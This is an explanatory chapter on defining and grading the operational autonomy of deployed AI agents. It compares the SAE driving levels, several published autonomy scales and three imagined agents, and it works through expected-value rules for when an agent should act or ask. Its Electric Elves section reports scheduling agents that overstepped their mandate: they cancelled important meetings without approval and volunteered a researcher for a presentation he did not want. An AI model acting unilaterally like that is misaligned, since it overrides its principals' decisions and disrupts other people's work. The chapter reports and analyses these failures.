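# Defining and measuring the operational autonomy of deployed AI agents

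## Agents, deployments and human supervision

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model chooses actions, other software carries them out, and the results feed into the model's next choice. Most agents that companies now deploy are built around a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in response to text. On its own, such a model only produces text. It becomes part of an agent when other software acts on that text, for example by sending an email or rescheduling a meeting.

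People often call AI agents autonomous because they can run for hours with nobody watching. But "autonomous" can also refer to how little people are involved while the system works, how much it is able to do, how much its owner lets it do, or where its goals come from. An agent can rank high on one of these and low on another, and much of the confusion in writing about agents comes from switching between these meanings.

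### What an agent consists of

Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. In *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of how researchers evaluate such systems, Lassiter and Bent (2026) note that even the leading developers stress different properties. OpenAI defines an agent as a system that accomplishes tasks on the user's behalf without help, while Anthropic requires that the language model itself direct the steps and the use of tools. A system can work independently without a model directing it, as a fixed script does when it files expense claims every night.

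A definition based on how an agent is built is easier to apply. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent built on a language model as having three parts. The model plans. The "harness" is the software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back to it. The "scaffold" is further software that gives the model particular tools, a memory or access to outside services. Together they run a loop: plan a step towards the task, act, observe the result, repeat. A system without that loop, such as a chatbot that answers a question and stops, is not an agent under this definition.

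Suppose someone asks an agent to find a time for a half-hour meeting with two colleagues. The harness passes the request and a list of available tools to the model. The model produces a short piece of structured text that names one tool, such as a calendar search, and fills in its arguments, here the two names, the range of dates and the length of the meeting. This is a tool call, a single action that an AI model takes through software. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces another call, perhaps to send an invitation. The loop ends when the model produces a final reply instead of another call, or when the harness stops it.

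A tool call can go wrong because the agent chose the wrong tool, supplied the wrong arguments, or should not have made a call at all. One benchmark that Lassiter and Bent describe counts a response as correct only if every tool and every argument matches the reference answer, or if the task required no call and the model made none. Whether a call retrieves information or sends something out also matters for supervision. Searching a calendar disturbs nobody, but sending an invitation may cause five people to rearrange their day.

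Reid and colleagues use words such as "plan" and "choose" to describe patterns of behaviour. An agent plans, in their sense, if it produces output that people would associate with planning if a person had produced it. This does not imply that the agent understands or intends anything. They also point out that self-driving cars, chess engines and rule-based automation run the loop as well as language models, though within much narrower limits.

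### One model, many deployments

A deployment is an agent at work in a particular setting. It includes the model and the software around it, the tools and accounts the agent can reach, the person or organisation it serves, and any arrangement for supervising it. The model is the easiest of these to reuse. A developer can sell thousands of customers access to the same model, and each customer can add different software, tools and rules. A single customer may also run many copies at once. Reid and colleagues call each running copy an instance and treat it as a separate entity because it has its own context, which is the instructions and results it has to work with.

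How closely people supervise an agent depends heavily on choices made outside the model. The harness may contain approval checkpoints, where the loop halts until a person agrees. Whoever sets up the deployment can add or remove these checkpoints without altering the model.

Saying only that a model "is autonomous" leaves out most of what a reader needs to know, because the person's role can change a great deal while the model stays the same. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) illustrates this with an imagined agent that keeps the same model, ordinary computer and four tools (operating a graphical interface, browsing the web, running code and writing documents) in every version. The request is also the same, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. In one version, the person does the planning, and the agent suggests search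 queries once the person opens a browser. In another, the agent drafts the plan and does the reading, then asks the person which strands of the literature deserve more attention.

The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Reid and colleagues add that the agent's actions ultimately trace back to the principal, which makes the term useful when something goes wrong. Someone other than the principal may give the instructions, as when an employee types a request on behalf of their employer. Feng and colleagues define an agent's user as whoever issues the initial request, so the user can be another AI system. For example, a chatbot that forwards a medical question to a specialist agent is that agent's user. The chatbot could not be the principal, because the authority in such a chain has to come from a person or an organisation.

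### In, on and out of the loop

An intervention is any point in a task where a person approves, corrects, answers or stops the agent. The definition is deliberately wide, covering both pressing an emergency stop and replying when the agent asks which of two Mondays the user meant.

Writers on automation commonly sort deployments by the person's role in overseeing the system's actions. A person in the loop approves each action before it happens. A person on the loop supervises while the system acts and can step in. If the person neither approves actions nor supervises them, the human is out of the loop.

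Engineers who study how people work with machines have used "in the loop" more strictly. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley class supervising and monitoring an automated system as out-of-the-loop performance, including watching for a critical event and even accepting or rejecting a computer's actions. By that standard, someone who clicks "approve" on every tool call is out of the loop, because the agent is doing the work.

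The common usage refers to a person's authority over the system, while the stricter one refers to their direct involvement in the task. Authority without involvement may give a person little control. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation was creating more and more jobs in which operators had "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". An operator in such a job may have the authority to stop the machine but fail to notice that it needs stopping.

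Lassiter and Bent report a related difficulty among users of present-day agents. In a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues, some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and some hesitated to give it any instructions because they could not tell how far it would go. A deployment can therefore formally place a person on the loop without that person knowing what the role involves.

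### Graded autonomy before AI agents

The idea that control can pass from person to machine by degrees is much older than language models. In the 1970s engineers wanted remotely controlled vehicles to do underwater work that was dangerous or impossible for divers. Steering a mechanical arm by hand through murky water was slow, and computers were not good enough to do the whole job, so it was practical to divide the work between the operator and the computer. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology an operator could program an arm to unscrew a nut. The arm turned the nut, pulled, and measured the resistance. High resistance meant the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm repeated the loop. The operator watched and could take over by pulling the control stick or pressing a stop button.

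*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed this field, but later researchers mostly remember it for its list of ten levels of automation. At level one, the person makes all the decisions and gives the computer a finished instruction to carry out. The computer offers options at level two, recommends one at level three and selects one at level four, and the person remains free to ignore it at all three levels. At level five, the computer acts on its selection if the person approves. At level six, it announces its next action early enough for the person to stop it. From level seven upwards, the computer does the whole job. It always reports afterwards at level seven, reports only on request at level eight, and reports at level nine only if it determines that the person should be told. At level ten, it also determines whether to do the job at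 all.

Human-in-the-loop control corresponds roughly to level five and human-on-the-loop control to level six. Much of the upper part of the scale concerns what the person is told, which is sensible because a person who never hears what the machine did has little chance to correct it. At level ten the machine also decides whether a job is worth doing, so it takes over part of the choice of goal as well as the work of achieving it.

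A scale for cars brought the idea to a far wider public. It goes back to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014). SAE is a standards body for vehicle engineers, and it has revised the document several times. The edition current in late 2026, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), has six levels. Its short descriptions, which SAE warns are not the full definitions, run as follows:

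| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Drives |
| 1 | Supports steering or speed | Supervises continually, intervenes when needed |
| 2 | Supports steering and speed | Supervises continually, intervenes when needed |
| 3 | Drives under defined conditions | Drives after an alert or an evident malfunction |
| 4 | Drives under defined conditions | Need not drive to mitigate risk |
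| 5 | Drives wherever and whenever a human could | Need not drive |

The important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3, where continual supervision ends. A Level 4 vehicle already needs no human driver within its limits, and Level 5 widens the range of conditions in which this is true.

SAE assigns a level to the feature engaged at a given moment, not to the car, so one car can operate at different levels in a single trip. The levels describe the roles that a design assigns, even when a driver doesn't perform them. In SAE's terms, a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is running still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. An SAE level therefore indicates how much supervision a design calls for, and finding out how much takes place would require observing drivers.

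Regulators found the levels convenient because a rule can specify which levels it covers. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the US Department of Transportation used them in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, and called the document the de facto global standard. China has gone further with a mandatory standard. According to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*, it binds manufacturers from July 2027, covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems, and requires those systems to drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human. Researchers have since proposed graded scales for AI agents, and policymakers who encounter them will often have the car levels in mind.

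The comparison with cars is limited because driving is one task, with a driver's seat and a fairly settled idea of what the driver should do. Agents do many kinds of work, and for most of these nobody has settled where the human supervisor fits in.

### Three example agents

Three imagined deployments show how much the arrangements can vary. Each has a narrow job and a goal that came from someone else.

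The calendar agent works for a manager, who is its principal. Its goal is to fit in the meetings she accepts and keep her week free of clashes. It can read her calendar, see when colleagues are free, send messages, and book, move or cancel meetings. Say a client asks for Tuesday at ten, when she has an internal review. The agent finds a gap on Wednesday that suits all five people in the review, moves the review there, writes to them, and books the client. It could have offered the client another time instead. The manager can switch the agent off or undo what it did, and her company's IT department can withdraw its access. The five colleagues can decline the new slot, but they cannot stop the agent.

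The grid controller works for a company that runs a high-voltage transmission network. Electricity spreads over every path open to it, so when one line fails, its load shifts onto the others. A line that carries too much current heats up and sags, and if protective equipment then disconnects it, the load shifts again. The controller's goal is to bring overloaded lines back within their limits while keeping customers connected. It can open and close switches in substations to reroute current, raise or lower the output of certain power stations, and charge or discharge batteries. Its inputs are measurements and its outputs are commands to equipment, so it need not contain a language model. The operators in the control room can stop it and return the network to manual control if they see the need in time.

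A manufacturer uses the purchasing agent to buy ten thousand bearings before the end of the month at the lowest price it can get, up to a ceiling set by the purchasing department. The agent can ask suppliers for quotes, make and reject offers, and accept one. It may be negotiating with a salesperson or with another agent acting for the supplier. The purchasing department can halt the agent at any moment. A supplier can break off the talks but cannot switch the agent off. Once the agent has accepted an offer, halting it does not undo the purchase. Reid and colleagues call this cross-boundary irreversibility. After a commitment has passed to another organisation, the first organisation cannot take it back alone, and any remedy can proceed only as fast as people or the legal process allow.

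"Human in the loop" describes particular actions better than it describes a whole agent, so the loop positions do not sort these agents neatly. A single setting could move the manager from approving every change, to seeing each change with an "undo" button beside it, to finding out when she opens her calendar. The control room can approve each command only if the overload lasts long enough for someone to read the proposal. The manufacturer might let its agent negotiate freely but require a person to sign the final acceptance, so that a person is in the loop for one tool call and out of it for the rest.

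All three agents could also run unattended. The calendar agent would then decide by itself that the review should move, the grid controller which switch to open, and the purchasing agent when to stop negotiating. But the goals came from the people and companies using them. The manager wanted an orderly week, the network company wanted its lines within their limits, and the manufacturer wanted cheap bearings. None of the agents formed a goal of its own, in the sense of coming to pursue something nobody had asked for. In what sense, then, is any of them autonomous?

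## What operational autonomy is and how it is graded

Operational autonomy is the extent to which a deployed agent decides and acts without human involvement, whatever the source of its goals. For example, a calendar agent that rearranges a manager's week without asking her has more operational autonomy than one that sends her a list of options, even though she gave both agents the same goal.

Published definitions of autonomy vary. Lassiter and Bent describe it as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance. Others are based on what a developer designed the agent to do, or on what happens once people use it. The same agent can rate high under one definition and low under another.

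### Autonomy by design and autonomy in use

Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which it is "designed to operate without user involvement". Involvement ranges from direct control to light supervision. They say "designed to" because they regard autonomy as a decision by developers, separate from the agent's abilities and surroundings.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models, describes autonomy as "an emergent characteristic of a deployment", not a fixed property of a model or system. The model's behaviour, how the user oversees it and the product's design all contribute. At the low end, an agent only carries out a person's explicit instructions. At the high end, it chooses both its actions and its methods, with little or no human involvement. Anthropic uses the word somewhat informally and does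 not attempt a precise definition.

Neither definition makes autonomy a property of the model alone. The two give different results when people use an agent in ways its developer did not plan. Suppose a developer builds an agent that must ask for approval before every action. Its autonomy is low by design, but a user who tires of the requests and clicks "approve" without reading them has left the decisions to the agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, asks for approval of each action by default, but users can turn this off, and experienced users do so more often. Conversely, a nervous user may interrupt an agent every few minutes even though its developer built it to finish long tasks alone.

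An agent's design is easier for an outsider to check than its use. An auditor can inspect the approval checkpoints before anyone has used the agent, but finding out how it is used requires records of what people did. Even good records can mislead, since Anthropic points out that an agent may appear in its data to run alone when a person reviews the work at a later stage that Anthropic cannot see.

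Operational autonomy depends on how people use an agent. The agent's design limits its autonomy and makes some patterns of use more likely, but the people involved can still do more or less than the designer expected.

Definitions of autonomy also differ in whose involvement they count. Feng and colleagues count other AI systems as users, so by their definition a medical agent that checks each step with the chatbot that called it has low autonomy, even if no person sees any of the exchange. Operational autonomy depends only on human involvement, so the chatbot's supervision does not reduce it. This makes it more useful for judging whether a person could have caught a mistake.

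Feng and colleagues also sketch a test for autonomy that doesn't quite match their definition. In this test, which they call an assisted evaluation, an agent first attempts a set of tasks with no user present. If its score reaches a chosen threshold, it receives the highest autonomy level. Otherwise, a standby user helps, at first only by approving or rejecting actions, and then more in each round until the agent reaches the threshold. The amount of help the agent needed determines its level.

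This test measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, which depends heavily on how capable it is. For example, a very capable agent might have an approval checkpoint before every step. If the evaluators leave the checkpoint in place, the agent stalls in the first round because nobody is there to approve anything. If they remove it, the agent finishes alone and gets the top level, although no customer would ever see it run that way. A weak agent will get a low level if its unaided work is poor, even if its developer built it to run unattended and its owner lets it. Feng and colleagues present the test as an early idea, and it would be more informative alongside a record of how much human involvement the deployed version requires.

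### Capability, permission, agency and automation

Capability is what a system can do under test conditions, whether or not anyone lets it. Permission is what the person or organisation deploying the agent allows it to do without asking. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares the agent to an employee who may be fully able to do a job alone but still need a manager's approval before starting.

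A capable agent that must ask before every step has little permission and low operational autonomy. If its owner removes the requirement to ask, its permission increases but its capability stays the same. Its operational autonomy will probably increase too, though an agent need not use all the permission it has. For example, a calendar agent with authority to move any meeting might still ask the manager about one that clashes with a funeral. Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for a related gap, between the autonomy a model could handle and the autonomy it exercises in use.

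Permission also differs from what the software makes possible. If the purchasing department forbids its agent to accept offers above the ceiling, but the software doesn't enforce that limit, the agent can exceed it by mistake. It would then have acted with more operational autonomy than anyone had granted it.

"Agency" is harder to define, and many writers treat it as a synonym for autonomy. Feng and colleagues use it to mean the capacity to form an intention and act on it. They accept that software may not have intentions in the full sense, so they use "intention" broadly for whatever prompts an action. In practice, an agent's tools largely determine its agency. In their example, an agent that can only call a calculator, but processes large volumes of calculations in the background without supervision, has low agency and high autonomy. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user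 for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. A developer can therefore reduce an agent's agency by removing a tool, or its autonomy by adding a checkpoint.

Plain automation is a more awkward case for any definition based on human involvement. A protective relay monitors a power line and, when the current exceeds a set value, signals a circuit breaker to disconnect the line. It can do this within milliseconds, too fast for anyone to approve each disconnection. If autonomy meant only the absence of human involvement, the relay would be highly autonomous, and so would the script that files expense claims every night.

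But the relay decides very little, because an engineer worked out in advance when it should trip. *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025), a framework for classifying AI systems, distinguishes between downstream freedom, which is a system's freedom from its operator while it runs, and upstream freedom, which is its freedom from the engineer who would otherwise specify how it should turn inputs into outputs. The relay has complete downstream freedom but no upstream freedom.

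Operational autonomy requires some of both, since the agent must decide as well as act. Suppose the company that runs the expense script adds a rule that sends any claim above a certain amount to an accountant. The script now has two possible outcomes, but a person still decided beforehand how to handle every case. If the company replaces the rule with a language model that reads each receipt and judges whether a dinner was a business expense, the system decides questions that nobody answered in advance. Both versions run at night without a person, but only the second has much operational autonomy.

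A trained model is also a fixed piece of software, with its numbers set before it processes any receipts, so the difference between automation and autonomy is one of degree. In practice, the difference is how much people can know in advance about what the system will do. An engineer can tell from the relay's setting what it will do at any given current, but the company's accountants will usually have to run the model to find out how it will handle a particular dinner.

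### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues grade autonomy by the role left to the user. At Level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. The agent may suggest an action but takes it only after the user agrees. At Level 2 the user is a collaborator. User and agent both plan and do parts of the work, and the user can edit what the agent produces or take over the agent's part at any time.

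At Level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent leads the planning and the work, and asks the user for preferences or specialist knowledge. The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over or edit the output directly. At Level 4 the user is an approver. The agent contacts the user only when it cannot resolve a problem alone, such as a missing password, or when it needs the user's agreement to a consequential action. When writing a report, for example, a Level 3 agent might ask what format the user wants, while a Level 4 agent would choose a format and ask the user to confirm it.

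At Level 5 the user is an observer, who can only read a log of the agent's activity and press an emergency off-switch. When the agent meets an obstacle, it keeps trying solutions or finds a way around it. Feng and colleagues think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, and they reject the idea that a higher level means a better agent. They do see a case for Level 5 in closed environments such as simulations, where mistakes cannot affect the outside world, and where a user's intervention would make the result worse, perhaps because the material is too complex for the user to follow.

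These roles correspond to the older terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". An approver is in the loop for certain actions and may be out of it for the rest. An observer watching the log is on the loop and has one rather blunt way to intervene.

The levels combine how often the agent consults the user with what the user can do without being asked, though these could vary separately. At higher levels, the agent asks less and the user can do less. But a developer could build an agent that never asks for anything and still lets the user edit, pause or take over at any time. It would resemble a Level 5 agent in how it works and a Level 2 agent in how much control the user has. No level describes this design, though it seems sensible for many office tasks.

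### Scales modelled on driving and a scale of permission

Some proposals follow the SAE levels for cars more closely. *Levels of Autonomy*, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for computer security, sets out six levels deliberately modelled on the structure of the SAE scale. At Level 0, the AI system supplies information and analysis while a person does the work.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) also grades autonomy from 0 to 5, as SAE does for cars, but treats it as one of four scales in an agent's profile. An agent's autonomy level rises with its independence from human oversight and control. The other scales are efficacy (the agent's effect on its surroundings), goal complexity, and generality (the range of roles and tasks in which it can operate effectively). The grid controller could score high on autonomy and low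 on generality, because it acts without waiting for people but has only one job.

Zheng and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil think that scales borrowed from driving often merge what a system can do with what it is allowed to do, so they propose two scales. Allowed Autonomy Levels (A1 to A5) grade permission, and Autonomous Capability Levels (C1 to C5) grade technical ability. Each capability level sets the highest permission level a system can be given.

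| Allowed level | Person's part | What the agent may do | Capability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | "Hands on" | Carry out a limited task when a person calls on it | C1: returns results on request |
| A2 | "Instructions on" | Give advice but take no action | C2: helps people make decisions |
| A3 | "Eyes on" | Carry out multi-step tasks under supervision | C3: completes tasks that people define |
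| A4 | "Mind on" | Pursue a goal within fixed constraints, without approval of each step | C4: plans and completes open-ended work from a goal |
| A5 | "Mind off" | Make and carry out decisions within authorised policies | C5: runs entire operations independently |

An organisation first assesses the agent's capability, which sets a ceiling on the allowed level. The organisation then considers how much harm the agent could do, whether people could reverse its actions and who would be accountable, and chooses a level at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, Zheng and colleagues say the application needs a redesign before deployment. They describe a company that uses a data-engineering agent with high capability but a lower allowed level, and they expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3.

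The scale is most informative where the consequences of failure change. From A2 to A3, the result of a failure changes from bad advice to an unwanted action. From A3 to A4, people stop supervising individual steps, so safety depends on how well they wrote the goal and constraints beforehand. At A3, each action needs a person's approval, a way to reverse it, or some other measure to limit the damage. A coding agent that saves its changes under version control can meet this condition because earlier versions remain available, but an agent that sends commands to a chemical process cannot count on undoing them.

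The ceilings are less convincing. A protective relay has C1 capability at most, so its highest allowed level would be A1, where a person starts every task. Yet power companies reasonably let relays act with nobody present, because a relay's behaviour is simple and predictable. Zheng and colleagues do write that an organisation may give a less capable system more freedom if its scope is tight, as a relay's is, but their table of ceilings does not allow this. They could reply that their scheme covers AI agents and a relay is not one, but the problem remains for narrow agents, because a controller that cannot make long plans may be safer to leave alone than one that can.

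### The case against a single scale

Porter and colleagues object to any scheme that gives a system one overall level. Such schemes combine characteristics that can vary separately, so many systems don't fit any level. The car industry, for example, uses labels such as "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" because it is unclear where Level 3 begins. The numbers also change meaning between industries. In one scheme for cars, a Level 3 vehicle has a person ready to take over, while in one for shipping, a Level 3 vessel does not.

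Porter and colleagues also worry that levels can be misused. A company can present a system as low-risk because its level is low, even though it works in fast-changing surroundings that make the supervisor's job difficult. A product's name can also suggest more independence than its level supports. They mention "Autopilot", a driver-assistance system at SAE Level 2, and cite research in which such marketing unjustifiably increased how safe people thought a system was.

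In 2000, Sheridan, who had co-written the original ten-level list, proposed an alternative to a single scale with Parasuraman and Wickens. They separated four functions of an automated system: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. Porter and colleagues explain that the aim was to help designers choose a suitable level of automation for each function.

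The purchasing agent shows why this can matter. In one version, the agent collects and compares quotes, and a person picks the supplier and places the order. In another, the roles are reversed. Each version automates two of the four functions, but the agent commits the company's money only in the second.

The four functions describe what happens inside a system but leave out how hard its job is. The ALFUS framework, produced in 2005 for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses three axes: independence from a human operator, the complexity of the mission and the complexity of the environment. A robot that mows a fenced lawn and one that searches a collapsed building might need equally little help from an operator. ALFUS would place them together on the first axis but far apart on the other two.

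INSYTE, the framework by Porter and colleagues, has eight axes, each scored from 0 to 5. Two concern how the system was designed. Underspecification is the degree to which the system works without explicit instructions on how to reach its objectives, and adaptiveness is its ability to cope with uncertainty and change. Two more axes cover the breadth and depth of what the system does, and another two cover the diversity and dynamism of its environment. The last two grade its independence from human intervention and from human oversight. An assessor plots the eight scores on a radar chart to show the overall pattern.

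The framework draws on 25 demonstration projects in fields ranging from health care to mining, and 16 researchers and practitioners tried it on systems such as robotaxis and medical robots. Porter and colleagues criticise Kasirzadeh and Gabriel for combining intervention and oversight in a single dimension. They point out that the law may require frequent monitoring of a system that rarely needs a person to step in.

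That is a good argument for splitting human involvement into two axes, but a weaker one for using all eight to measure only how autonomous a deployment is. The other six INSYTE axes describe the system's construction, its job and its surroundings. These affect how risky it is to leave the system unsupervised, and underspecification helps to separate an agent from a relay, but a system can change on most of them without any change in what people do. Porter and colleagues say that the chart summarises a system's overall capability, which includes more than its independence from people.

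### The three agents on three schemes

The details of a deployment affect its level, so suppose the three agents work as follows. The calendar agent changes bookings without asking, contacts the manager only when it can't find a free slot, and shows her each change with an undo button. The grid controller learned by trial and error in a complete simulation of the network. It sends commands within limits that engineers set, while operators watch continuously and can return the network to manual control. The purchasing agent negotiates freely, but a person must sign before it accepts an offer.

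The table applies the published descriptions to these versions. The scores involve judgement, and another assessor might well set several of the INSYTE scores one level higher or lower.

| Scheme | Calendar agent | Grid controller | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues: user's role (1–5) | 4, approver | 5, observer | 4, approver |
| Zheng and colleagues: allowed autonomy (A1–A5) | A3 | A4 | A3 |
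| INSYTE: underspecification (0–5) | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| INSYTE: adaptiveness (0–5) | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| INSYTE: breadth of function (0–5) | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| INSYTE: depth of function (0–5) | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| INSYTE: environmental diversity (0–5) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| INSYTE: environmental dynamism (0–5) | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| INSYTE: independence from intervention (0–5) | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| INSYTE: independence from oversight (0–5) | 3 | 0 | 3 |

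The calendar agent is at Level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, one step below the top, because it rarely needs the manager. Zheng and colleagues' scale places it in the middle, at A3, because the manager sees every change and can reverse it. The A3 grade is open to dispute because the undo button restores the calendar but does not help a colleague who has already cancelled a train to make the new time. An assessor who counted such effects might say the agent's actions are not reversible and that it needs A4 permission.

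The purchasing agent shares a level with the calendar agent on both ladders, but for different reasons. It contacts a person because it needs a signature, and that signature is also the safeguard that keeps it at A3. The calendar agent can get through most weeks without the manager doing anything, whereas the purchasing agent cannot complete any purchase alone. On INSYTE's measure of independence from intervention, the calendar agent therefore scores 4 and the purchasing agent scores 2.

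The grid controller is the hardest to grade. Feng and colleagues' scheme puts it at Level 5 because the operators can control it only by switching it off and running the network themselves. On the scale of permission, it cannot be at A3 because nobody approves its commands and the effects of a wrong one may spread before anyone can reverse it. That leaves A4, but people at A4 no longer supervise individual steps, and these operators watch all the time, which is the "eyes on" role of A3. The controller therefore combines the human role of A3 with the potential consequences of A4.

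INSYTE deals with this by giving the controller 5 for independence from intervention and 0 for independence from oversight. Both scores can be right because the controller does its job without help, but the company still requires someone to watch it. A single score halfway between them would wrongly suggest that the controller needs moderate help and moderate supervision.

The table also shows why a high autonomy level is a poor guide to sophistication. The grid controller has the highest level of the three on both ladders, but it scores lowest on underspecification, adaptiveness and breadth. It can run without help partly because engineers designed it for a narrow task.

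### Why simple levels persist

Defenders of simple levels can accept most of this and still prefer them, because eight axes with six levels each allow 6<sup>8</sup>, or about 1.7 million, patterns. A regulator could not write a rule for each one, and few managers could remember what more than a handful meant.

Zheng and colleagues argue from practice that reviewers may apply an overly complicated framework inconsistently or ignore it, because in a large company they include lawyers and risk specialists as well as engineers. Zheng and colleagues settled on five allowed levels as a compromise between detail and ease of use, and they accept that other organisations may want a different number. They define the levels by who makes decisions and by observable behaviour, because a definition tied to a particular model or benchmark would soon be out of date.

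The Cloud Security Alliance proposal estimates that most organisations using agents have no formal way of classifying the agents' autonomy and make decisions case by case. The estimate is rough, since it comes from conversations with practitioners and various industry surveys. If it is right, many organisations would gain something from even a crude scale.

Levels also give people in different professions a common vocabulary. VentureBeat's *We keep talking about AI agents* presents the SAE levels as perhaps the most successful way to describe how responsibility passes gradually from a person to a machine. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that levels have helped people compare systems and plan their development, and that some US states have used the SAE levels in legislation. They also quote a British minister who told Parliament that the SAE levels lacked the precision needed for technical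 standards. A term can be clear enough for an engineer and a lawyer to discuss a system but too vague for a test that a product must pass.

A simple scale works best when it grades one thing. The boundary between SAE Levels 2 and 3 is useful because it marks a specific change in what the driver has to do. Scales for agents work less well when one number combines the person's role, the scope of the task and whether mistakes can be undone, as the grid controller example shows. Readers also misinterpret these scales when they take a level as a measure of risk or skill.

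An organisation can avoid some of the difficulty by assigning levels to actions instead of whole agents, much as SAE assigns them to the driving feature in use instead of the car. The purchasing agent could then have a high level for requesting quotes and a low one for accepting an offer. A single level for the whole agent would either slow down its requests for quotes or let it accept offers without a check.

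## Scheduling and negotiation agents: acting with someone else's authority

When the calendar agent moves a meeting or the purchasing agent accepts a price, it uses authority that belongs to its principal. The principal grants this authority through a mandate, which *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) describes as an authorisation that covers what an agent may do on someone's behalf and that the person can revoke. Few mandates cover everything. A manager who lets an agent rearrange her week may never have considered whether it can move a meeting with her own boss, and a purchasing department that sets a ceiling price may not have said how hard to bargain. Without clear instructions, the agent has to decide whether to act, ask or wait.

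### The Electric Elves

In 2000 a research group at the University of Southern California handed part of its office routine to software agents. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe the project, Electric Elves, in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*. Each member of the group had an agent named Friday, which could reschedule its user's meetings, volunteer the user for research presentations, order lunch and post the user's location on a web page.

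Friday's hardest and most frequent decision was whether its user would get to a meeting on time. If it did nothing, colleagues might wait for someone who was not coming, but if it wrongly told them that the user would be absent, it could spoil the meeting. The user usually knew the answer but did not always reply when Friday asked.

The first version of Friday learned from examples. Whenever a decision came up, it recorded about a dozen facts about the situation and asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. A standard learning program turned the answers into two decision trees, which are branching sets of questions. Friday used one tree to choose an action and the other to decide whether to ask first. Early tests went well, but once Friday had learned to ask about a certain kind of meeting, it would wait indefinitely for a reply, which kept everyone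 else waiting too. The researchers therefore had Friday act alone if the user did not answer within five minutes.

In daily use, this version failed badly. One Friday agent cancelled Tambe's meeting with his division director because it had overgeneralised from its training examples. Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. A third postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. Tambe's agent also volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give.

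The time limit passed control back to Friday regardless of how serious a mistake would be, so Friday could cancel a director's meeting as readily as it could postpone a chat between colleagues. The agent that postponed a meeting 50 times had a different problem. It applied its rule correctly each time, but the rule didn't account for how annoying the delays would be in total.

### When to act, ask or wait

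A better rule compares what each option is likely to be worth. Suppose the calendar agent is considering whether to move a meeting. A right move is worth 10 points to the people involved and a wrong one costs them 50. If the agent is right with probability *p*, acting alone is worth on average

10*p* − 50(1 − *p*) = 60*p* − 50.

Asking the manager costs 1 point because it interrupts her. She replies in time with probability 0.7, and her answer leads to an outcome worth 10. If she does not reply in time, the delay costs 5. Asking is therefore worth

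0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 − 1 = 4.5.

The agent should act alone only if 60*p* − 50 is greater than 4.5, which requires it to be more than about 91% sure. At 85%, its expected gain from acting is only 1 point, so it should ask.

Changing one assumption at a time shows how much the threshold depends on the circumstances.

| Situation | Value of asking | Act alone if more than |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 4.5 | 91% sure |
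| The manager is on a flight, and the chance of a timely reply falls to 0.2 | −3 | 78% sure |
| The agent can easily undo a wrong move, which costs 10 instead of 50 | 4.5 | 73% sure |
| The agent first postpones the meeting, at a cost of 2, and the chance of a timely reply rises to 0.95 | 6.25 | 94% sure |

When the manager is on a flight, the agent needs less certainty to act alone, but only because asking has become less useful. It is no better at making the decision. If the agent is 80% sure, acting is worth −2 and asking is worth −3, so it would act even though both options are poor. This is a good reason to give it a third option, such as a short postponement.

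The rule also depends on the agent's confidence being accurate. An agent that is 95% sure expects to gain 7 points by acting, but if it is right only 80% of the time when it is that confident, it loses 2 points on average. The points also have to include effects on other people. An agent that counted only the manager's convenience would move the five-person review too readily.

This is an example of adjustable autonomy, a design in which a rule determines when control passes between agent and person during a task. The calendar agent might act alone on one meeting and ask about the next, even though its model and permissions have not changed.

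### The model behind the second version

Scerri and colleagues built their replacement on the same idea but let Friday plan several steps ahead. It could ask the user, wait, postpone the meeting to gain time, ask again, and finally decide alone. They calculated the value of such a sequence from the quality of each party's decisions, the chance of a reply at each moment, the harm of keeping people waiting, and the benefits and drawbacks of a postponement.

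For example, suppose Friday asks its user and then acts alone if it has no reply by time *T*. The expected value of this plan is

∫₀ᵀ P(t) [Q<sub>user</sub>(t) − W(t)] dt + S(T) [Q<sub>agent</sub>(T) − W(T)].

P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time *t*, and S(T) is the probability that the user has not replied by *T*. Each Q is the expected quality of a decision by the user or the agent, and W is the penalty for having waited that long. The integral covers the cases where the user replies, and the final term covers those where Friday has to decide.

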